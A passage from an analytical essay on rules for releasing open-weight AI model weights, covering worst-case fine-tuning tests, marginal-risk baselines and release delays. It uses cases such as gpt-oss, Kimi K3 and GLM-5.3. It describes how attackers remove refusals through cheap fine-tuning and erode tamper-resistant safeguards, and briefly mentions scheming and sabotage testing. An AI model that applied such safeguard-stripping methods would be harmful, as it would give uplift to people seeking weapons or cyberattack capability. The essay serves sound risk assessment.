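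METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the draft paper with the published version, and METR had used it in discussing the criteria for High. METR found this part of the process the least satisfactory, and the removal means readers know less about it than about the rest.

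### Which attacker the tester should imitate

A tester can't imitate every attacker, and needn't imitate an organisation that could train an equally capable model from scratch, since it would gain little by downloading one. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This is close to a principled limit, because it describes the strongest attacker who still needs the release.

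However, people with no harmful intent could also make a model more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training a model for ordinary scientific work could also raise its dangerous capabilities.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups:

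- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers fine-tune the model with public software and modest computing power.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

Modified copies can circulate among all four groups, so a tester should assume that the most capable modifier available alters the model and the least skilled user uses it. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, so the tester would train the model as a well-resourced team might, then measure how much it helps a novice.

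Wallace and colleagues did the first half of this. They point out that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data, so their scores are a generous estimate of what a novice could achieve alone. But their benchmarks measure the model's own answers, and a novice may not be able to act on a correct answer. Cost may also be an obstacle. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power to run as well as to fine-tune, and downloading someone else's modified copy saves only the cost of fine-tuning.

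Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Developers would fill in this profile before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. That would make results from different companies easier to compare. It would also stop a developer from deciding, after an unwelcome score, that the attacker had been unrealistic.

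In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker with plenty of skill and money, but they don't specify how long the attacker has. This omission is important for an open-weight model because nobody can take the weights away from an attacker who works slowly.

The number of attempts matters as well. An attacker can run the same task again and again until the model succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimate the effect with this formula:

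chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. *α* would be 1 if the attempts were independent. A smaller *α* means repeated attempts help less, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag set.

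They thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for flaws. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The same model might therefore be above the threshold for a patient attacker with a copy of the target's software and below it for someone who gets only a few attempts.

### Why the score is a lower bound

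According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI did its analysis to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. Tse and colleagues likewise say that ordinary tests give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while tests that modify the model give tighter upper bounds. Strictly speaking, neither kind of test can give an upper bound, because a tester who gets a model to score 58 hasn't ruled out that someone else could get it to 60.

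The score is an upper bound only for attackers who are no better at fine-tuning than the tester. OpenAI had good grounds for assuming this in August 2025 because it used the same training system it used for its own reasoning models. The assumption is weaker for a small developer with a large model, and it weakens over time as later methods become available to everyone who kept a copy of the model.

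Wallace and colleagues list several things a determined attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. The cyber data, for instance, contained no real flaws unknown to defenders. They gave the model simple tools, although earlier research had shown that dividing work among several agents can improve performance. They also did not repeat pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model absorbs most of its knowledge.

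That last omission could matter because OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data, and an attacker might put it back. The evidence on how much this would help is mixed. OpenAI had also roughly halved the text in several ordinary biology datasets, but not for o4-mini. With refusals removed, the two models performed about equally well in biology, which suggests that restoring the text would bring no quick gains.

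By contrast, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could sometimes quickly restore knowledge that developers had filtered out. It studied specialised biology models, not general language models like gpt-oss, so the two results don't contradict each other. A cautious tester would try restoring the missing material before assuming that it made no difference.

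Fine-tuning is also only one way to change a model. People can merge it with another model, compress it, or interfere with its internal calculations while it runs. Casper and colleagues say that most research on whether safeguards survive tampering has focused on fine-tuning, and that safeguards which resist some attacks can fail against others. Even within fine-tuning, the choice of data and settings can greatly change the result, and Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which combinations a tester has to try.

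Stopping the fine-tuning too early is another source of error. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lets the attacker choose the data, the training objective and the number of training steps. According to its subtitle, defences against malicious fine-tuning "erode under continued training". The study counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. It tracks these with two measures of prediction error. One falls as the model gets better at producing harmful answers, and the other rises if training damages its ordinary skills.

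A tester could use the same pair of measures to interpret a low score. If the model complies but has lost its general ability, the fine-tuning was clumsy and a more careful attacker might do better. If its general ability is intact and the score has stopped rising, the low score is more convincing.

The 5-point test error in the invented example covers only chance variation, which can push a score up or down and shrinks as the developer asks more questions. It doesn't cover missed attacks, which always make the model look safer than it is and which more questions won't reveal.

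One possible allowance is to plot the score against the effort spent, extend the curve to the budget of the attacker the developer has described, and use the score at that point. Suppose the tester had recorded 54 after using a quarter of its budget, 56 after half and 58 at the end. Each doubling added 2 points, so an attacker with twice the budget might reach 60, and the model would no longer be below the threshold. If the score had levelled off at 58 halfway through, doubling the budget would probably add little. Extending the curve would keep the result from depending on the size of the tester's budget, but it would not account for new attack methods.

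A second team's attack could provide another allowance. If outsiders with the same budget got the model to 61, the developer would know that its own attack had missed at least 3 points and that the model should fail. The outside team would need full access to the weights and internal states, as Tse and colleagues say auditors of open-weight models do. METR's review was useful, but it examined the method and can't replace a second attack.

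If the developer used both allowances, it could reasonably take the higher of the two estimates. It should not simply add the allowances, because the second team's extra points might come from the same training that the first team would have done with more money.

Some harms would not show up in the score however hard the tester tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A model could be useful for that without being especially good at biology or hacking.

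The test will also become less decisive as models approach the threshold. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also expected that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. A company that hosts its model can respond to this doubt by adding safeguards. Under the worst-case rule, a developer with the same doubt about a model it wanted to release would have to keep the weights private, even if the model's true capability was below the threshold.

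### Which developers publish such a test

Few developers report testing their models after worst-case fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests in which the developer had tampered with the model. The others, including those on Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, mentioned none. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run a test without reporting it, and they did not judge the quality of what developers reported.

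The record for 2026 is less complete. The review by Paskov and colleagues ran to April 2026, but its standard was broader than whether a worst-case fine-tuning test had been published.

Z.AI has since endorsed the test as necessary in the framework it co-wrote. When it released GLM-5.3, it first let approved security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of a staged release. They don't say whether the partners fine-tuned the model or what score would have stopped the release, so their account doesn't show that Z.AI applied the rule.

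Developers have little outside pressure to disclose more. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. It also describes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directing federal agencies to adopt a voluntary pre-release review and develop a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities. Government testers could give a developer an independent threshold, but the public could not check it if it were classified.

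Cost may explain why some developers report no such tests. A small developer can't spend millions of dollars attacking every model, and Tse and colleagues accept simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. A cheap first test is to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

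In the gpt-oss results, that first step, removing refusals, revealed 62.5 of the eventual 71.5 points on the long-form biology questions. It revealed none of the gain on tacit knowledge; almost all of that gain came from training the model to use a browser. A small developer could reasonably stop after the cheap test if the model was far below the threshold. But in the invented example, 2 points separate the fine-tuned model from failure, so the developer would need the full test.

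## Comparing the model with what can already be downloaded

Under the worst-case rule, a developer compares its fine-tuned model with a fixed threshold. It could instead base the decision on marginal risk, comparing the model with the best one that people can already download and publishing the weights if the new model adds little to what attackers can do.

In the invented example, the best downloadable model scores 55 and the new model scores 58 after the same fine-tuning. If the developer tolerates an increase of up to 5 points, the open-release threshold is 60 and the new model passes. Both scores have to come from fine-tuned models, because a developer that compared its own model's score of 50 before fine-tuning with the other model's 55 would wrongly conclude that its model was weaker.

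The margin is 20 points, the same as under the one-tier rule, but only by coincidence. This rule sets the open-weight threshold by measuring upward from the open frontier (the most capable models whose weights are public), so the margin depends on what other developers have released. If a competitor published the weights of a model scoring 75, the threshold would rise to 80 and the margin would disappear, even without new evidence about how dangerous a model scoring 80 is.

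### From a standard of evidence to a release rule

Researchers first used marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, to judge evidence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued for comparing the risk from an open-weight model with the risk from closed models and older technology such as search engines. Showing that a model can explain something dangerous is weak evidence of added risk if a web search turns up the same explanation. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made similar comparisons in a July 2024 report, and recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them immediately. Neither publication gave a figure for how much added risk would be too much.

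Tse and colleagues have since built the comparison into their framework. They consider the added risk minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and they recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. But because that frontier keeps rising, a model can be well below it and still need safeguards. In the example, the frontier is at 70 and rises 2 points a month, so it will reach 90 in ten months. A model scoring 70 will then be 20 points behind, but still 10 points above the level at which a model needs safeguards.

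OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI probably could not meet that last condition if it published the model's weights.

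The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets a developer skip some outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer can't use a reference model if it has good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it a valid reference. The clause reduces the testing a developer must do but doesn't govern whether it may release the weights.

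Developers mostly measure what a model adds by comparing benchmark scores. Zhang regards human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, as the direct way to measure marginal uplift. For a release decision, the comparison group should have the best model already available for download. If it had only a search engine, the trial would measure what AI adds in general and would overstate the effect of one more release.

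### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, a US company, relied on this comparison when it published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, neither was among the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

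The company's internal tests covered the two models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The tests also covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models could use tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models on all of these tests.

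Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyber capability, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

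Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and cyber tests on them. These versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

That is plausible for models behind the open frontier, but outsiders can't check it. Thinking Machines published no scores, did not name the models it used for comparison, and did not say how much added risk it would have considered material. Its fine-tuning also seems to have been lighter than OpenAI's. It describes training the models to comply, whereas OpenAI went on to train gpt-oss in biology and hacking.

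Thinking Machines says that finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, and handling of images and audio could make harmful capability easier to use.

Capability scores leave out cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 comparison by A Security, a company that sells AI security tools. Of the flaws A Security had planted in test applications, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, and GLM-5.3, also open-weight, found 86% at $10.49. The thirteenfold gap is rough because A Security priced the two models differently and left out some costs. Even so, someone comparing only the scores would see a small improvement and miss a large drop in the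 cost of finding flaws.

In the invented example, a new model that scored 55 and ran on a laptop could add more risk than one that scored 58 and needed a rack of servers.

### How small increases add up

A tolerance of 5 points is less strict than it may sound, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. Once the model scoring 58 is public, someone may publish one at 63, and later releases may reach 68, 73, 78 and 83. The release at 63 is already above the safeguard threshold of 60. The fifth release, at 83, is above the deployment ceiling, so anyone could download a model that the developer would refuse to host even with safeguards.

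| Best downloadable model | Open-release threshold | Margin below the ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60 | 20 |
| 58 | 63 | 17 |
| 63 | 68 | 12 |
| 68 | 73 | 7 |
| 73 | 78 | 2 |
| 78 | 83 | −3 |

Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold.

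Equal increases in points may not add equal harm. Suppose again that the expected harm from an unprotected model doubles every 5 points. The five releases from 63 to 83 would together multiply it by 32, and the last would add 16 times as much harm as the first. The developer could instead limit the harm each release adds, which would slow the climb but not stop it. If no release could add more harm than the step from 58 to 63 did, the fifth would reach only about 71, and it would take 21 releases to pass the ceiling.

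Each score could also be off by 5 points because of test error, so the difference between two scores could be off by about 7 if the errors are independent. The new model's 3-point lead might be a 4-point deficit or a 10-point lead. If the developer only has to show that the test found no clear increase, a noisier test is easier to pass. Requiring even the high estimate to stay within the tolerance would be safer. The new model would then fail, because its high estimate is 10 points and the tolerance is 5.

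One fix is to freeze the baseline for a year. If the best model downloadable on 1 January scored 55, and every release that year had to stay within 5 points of it, none could score above 60. But if someone ignored the limit and published a model that scored 75, the baseline would rise to 75 the following January.

A cumulative limit would avoid the yearly reset. Developers might agree to raise the open frontier by no more than 10 points in total, from 55 to 65. But if they shared the allowance, two releases could use it up, which would give each company a reason to release first. If each developer had its own allowance, ten of them could in principle raise the frontier by 100 points.

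The most reliable fix is an absolute ceiling. The developer would publish a model only if it scored both within 5 points of the baseline and below 60. The new model would pass, and the next one, at 63, would fail. However, once the best downloadable model reached 55, only the ceiling would affect the decision.

A less strict rule could use the comparison as an exception, letting a developer publish a model that was below 60 *or* added little to what was already public. OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases treats safeguards in roughly this way. The choice between "and" and "or" matters more than the size of the tolerance, because "or" lets small additions accumulate from release to release, which the ceiling was meant to stop.

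The argument for the exception is that withholding a model achieves little when attackers can download an equal one. I think this is right, but it supports only a tolerance of zero. It justifies publishing a second model at 55 but not one at 58. With a tolerance of zero, the open frontier would rise only through testing mistakes or when someone ignored the rule.

### What Kimi K3 did to the baseline

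Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It later released the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's cyber capability before the weights were released.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, and with leading closed US models. The testers used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The more exact ExploitBench scores in the first row come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

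| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The four publicly released models that had done this in earlier tests all had closed weights. The simulated network had no active defenders, and K3 started with access to it, so a real company would usually be a harder target. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

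The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, of the open-weight models the company had evaluated, K3 was the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of those challenges. K3 solved no challenges in FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets.

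Whether K3 would pass the marginal-risk rule depends on the baseline. K3 scored about 8 points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so it would fail against that baseline with a 5-point tolerance. It would easily pass against the leading closed models, which it trailed by 44 points. GLM-5.2 is the better baseline because anyone could download it, whereas the public could not use the closed models as tested, with their system-level safeguards switched off.

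These results are preliminary and don't cover biology, and the ExploitBench comparison rests on only 41 flaws. If a developer accepted the results and kept the 5-point tolerance, K3 would have raised the ExploitBench limit for releasing the next model's weights from about 29% to about 37%.

The next step was much larger. In October, Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro and promised its weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

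| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as intended for release | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of the release version. The company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

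K3.1 Pro scored no higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test. Even the version without the cuts was only 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's, so Moonshot could have published that version too under a 5-point tolerance. Yet K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, whose weights Moonshot had published only about three months earlier.

The comparison with K3 also shows how far a published model can improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. People who had downloaded K3 therefore had the starting point for a model that could solve 90.5% of the tasks, although few could have afforded the training. A baseline of 33.3%, K3's score as released, would understate what a well-resourced attacker could get from K3.

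According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot justifies releasing the model by claiming that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this, because the key comparison uses an internal benchmark. Comparing the model with closed models is also a looser standard than comparing it with other downloadable models, because closed models come with monitoring and filters.

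It can be hard to tell which downloadable model is best, because tests rank them differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, while A Security's test put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead of it. A developer that chose the test after seeing the results could often find one on which its own model added little to what can already be downloaded, so developers should name the test and the baseline model in advance.

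### When only one developer keeps a margin

Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but attackers could still download DeepSeek's model. On Moonshot's figures, the best downloadable score would be 85.7% with the cuts and 90.5% without them. The cuts therefore lowered the best downloadable score by 4.8 points, about half as much as they lowered K3.1 Pro's own score. That effect would disappear if DeepSeek published a model next month that scored 91%.

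A developer's restraint matters most when its model is well ahead of anything public. When K3 came out, publishing one of the leading closed US models would have raised the best downloadable ExploitBench score from about 32% to about 76%. Keeping those weights private prevented that increase, regardless of what Moonshot did. In the invented example, if a competitor with no margin publishes a model that scores 70, a developer with a model at 65 would achieve little by withholding it, but one with a model at 78 would still keep 8 points of capability from the public.

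Other developers may have little reason to follow OpenAI's example. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. They call OpenAI's comparison with existing models "a moving target" and want shared standards for open releases.

A margin would also put some companies at a disadvantage. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing a strong model can spread a company's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. US export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, which makes this strategy more attractive to them. If Moonshot were asked to keep its weights private, it would lose a way of competing that OpenAI and Anthropic need less.

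Governments could impose a common margin, but critics usually object that a ban would stop legitimate users while attackers downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A US ban could apply to those services.

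His reply is stronger for very large models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Someone without a lot of expensive hardware would have to rent some or use a copy that another company hosts. A ban would do less against a well-resourced group with its own servers, or against a small model that runs on a laptop.

MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign developers and hosts, so he looks to cooperation with China instead. In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. If officials applied those controls to the weights of general-purpose models, they could slow the rise in capability of the best open-weight models, which come mainly from China. The US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight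 models, so American developers have to decide for themselves whether a release adds too much to what can already be downloaded.

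## Keeping open releases a set time behind closed models

A developer could instead release a model's weights only once closed models have been as capable for a set number of months. Moonshot used the same reasoning to defend Kimi K3.1 Pro, citing a three-month gap.

In the invented example, the closed frontier is at 70 and rises 2 points a month, so six months ago it was at 58. A six-month lag sets the open-release threshold at 58, which makes the margin 22 points. The new model scores 50 as released and 58 after worst-case fine-tuning, so it passes on either score. A twelve-month lag sets the threshold at 46 and makes the margin 34 points. The developer would then have to wait two months if it used the as-released score, or six months if it used the fine-tuned score.

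Open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones without anyone deciding that they should. Nobody controls that lag, and it can shrink at any time, so it can't serve as a margin. A developer creates a margin by committing to wait, and a government could require every developer to wait. Some promises and proposed rules instead set a deadline by which a company should publish a model, with no minimum waiting period.

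### What the delay is for

While only hosted models have a capability, the companies that run them can see how people try to misuse it and warn others. This works best if the developer hosts the same model before releasing its weights. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines favours starting with a monitored service and widening access to a full open-weight release only when the evidence supports it.

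A set delay works less well when one company hosts a model and another publishes an equally capable one, because the second company learns only what the first discloses. The first company's safeguards may also block the most serious attempts, so nobody finds out how much harm they would have done. A patient attacker can also wait until the weights are released.

The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the most capable closed models before attackers have similar ones without the safeguards. A software company could use a closed model to find flaws in its own code, fix them and release an update before attackers could find them with an open-weight model.

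AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching a given level of capability falls quickly once one model has reached it. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a small number of huge computing clusters, but to keep one dangerous capability from terrorists, it has to watch more and more people who need less and less equipment. Toner thinks such controls would become both invasive and ineffective.

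She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The delay may be shorter than she estimated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

In a related argument, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They therefore urge more work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

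Toner's buffer can begin before any closed model has the dangerous capability. It starts when people can clearly see that the capability is coming and ends when it is widely available, so in effect:

buffer = warning before a closed model has the capability + lag before an open-weight model has it

If tests give three months' warning and open-weight models follow six months after closed ones, defenders have a nine-month buffer. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer without delaying any release. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

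For cyber defence, she suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them change their practices, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in the field.

Toner supports keeping frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later, but she doesn't specify how long the delay should be. She reports that some people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want measures such as a delay of a year or two. In the invented example, a delay of one to two years would put the threshold between 46 and 22.

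She limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that a buffer would help against AI takeover, because people have long adapted to tools that criminals can use but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. She also accepts that if AI advances very fast, the buffer could be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

### How long the lag has been

The table includes measurements from Epoch AI, AISI, CAISI and Lyptus Research of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The Lyptus study appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. CAISI's figures come from comparing the release dates of open and closed models it found to be similar.

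| Measurement | Capability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

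For its first measurement, Epoch AI took each score that closed models had reached on its general index and counted the months until an open-weight model matched it. It counted scores as matching if the difference between them was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounds to three.

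The average includes a period with no lag. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, the model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, on the index. The lag returned about seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-mini, so anyone relying on the lag for protection would have had none until then.

For the 2026 measurement, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. This differs from the earlier method, which could explain part of the increase from 3.5 to 4 months, and 4 is within the earlier confidence interval anyway. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that in September Mozilla also put the gap at just over four months.

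Epoch thinks open-weight models may lag closed ones by longer than it estimated. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found them 6 to 10 months behind closed models, so the lag seems to have narrowed. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also did little to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

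A capability that closed models reached months ago can still become easier to abuse if it gets cheaper to use. AISI put the cost of one network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Epoch AI's cyber figure comes from an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Lyptus Research measured how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete, and found that this time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because it estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

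These differences could decide whether a model complied with a required lag. Suppose a government had required a six-month lag when Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model would have passed on overall capability, which CAISI found similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but failed on cyber capability, which CAISI found similar to that of a closed model from February 2026. It would also have failed on AISI's short tasks but passed on the simulated network. If the rule specified only the number of months, the result would depend on who chose the test.

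All these measurements show how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it, but defenders want to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. AISI warns that its result can't predict this. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed, and open-weight models could take more or less time than usual to match them.

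### Converting months into capability

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 14 to 15 points a year on its general index, or about 5 points in four months. Yet Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points in 2026, which would take six to seven months to cross at that rate.

The two figures differ mainly because Epoch used different standards of comparison. The 8-point gap is the average difference between the best estimates for open and closed models. For the time lag, Epoch resampled its data many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model can pass that test while its best estimate is still several points lower. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Six months corresponds to 7 to 7.5 points, which roughly agrees with the 8-point gap and its 90% confidence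 interval of 7 to 11.

Dividing 8 points by 4 months therefore gives too high a rate: 24 points a year, when the frontier has been rising by 14 or 15. The invented test also rises 24 points a year, but that is an assumption about a fictional test with its own scale, so it doesn't conflict with Epoch's data.

The choice of standard would also affect when a developer could release a model. The 5% test, which produced the four-month figure, gives a shorter lag but is more cautious, because it treats an open-weight model as equal to a recent closed model as soon as that is plausible. Under a six-month rule, a developer could publish a typical leading open-weight model from early 2026 if regulators compared best estimates, but would have to wait about two more months if they used the 5% test.

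### What developers have promised

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a public promise about timing. In August 2025 it published the weights of a model that Musk called Grok 2.5 and that European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists under the older name. Musk added that Grok 3 would become open source "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Since xAI had unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, the weights would have come out about a year after the model.

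TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that Musk answered "Yes" to a question about making Grok 3 openly available in February 2026, when the six months were up. xAI apparently didn't follow through. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* said the model was still unavailable a year after the original promise. This is weak evidence because the page only summarises a Reddit discussion, and xAI may have published the weights since.

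The missed date probably made little difference to attackers. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Grok 3 at 138.0 on its general index and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public, at 139.6. The delay mattered more to people who wanted to study Grok 3 or build products on it.

The promise would have been a poor safety rule even if xAI had kept it. Musk counted the delay from the date of an announcement and included no test of what the model could do. Under the same policy, a company whose model was two years ahead of its competitors could wait a year and still give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

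Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's capability. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said safety work would delay the release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

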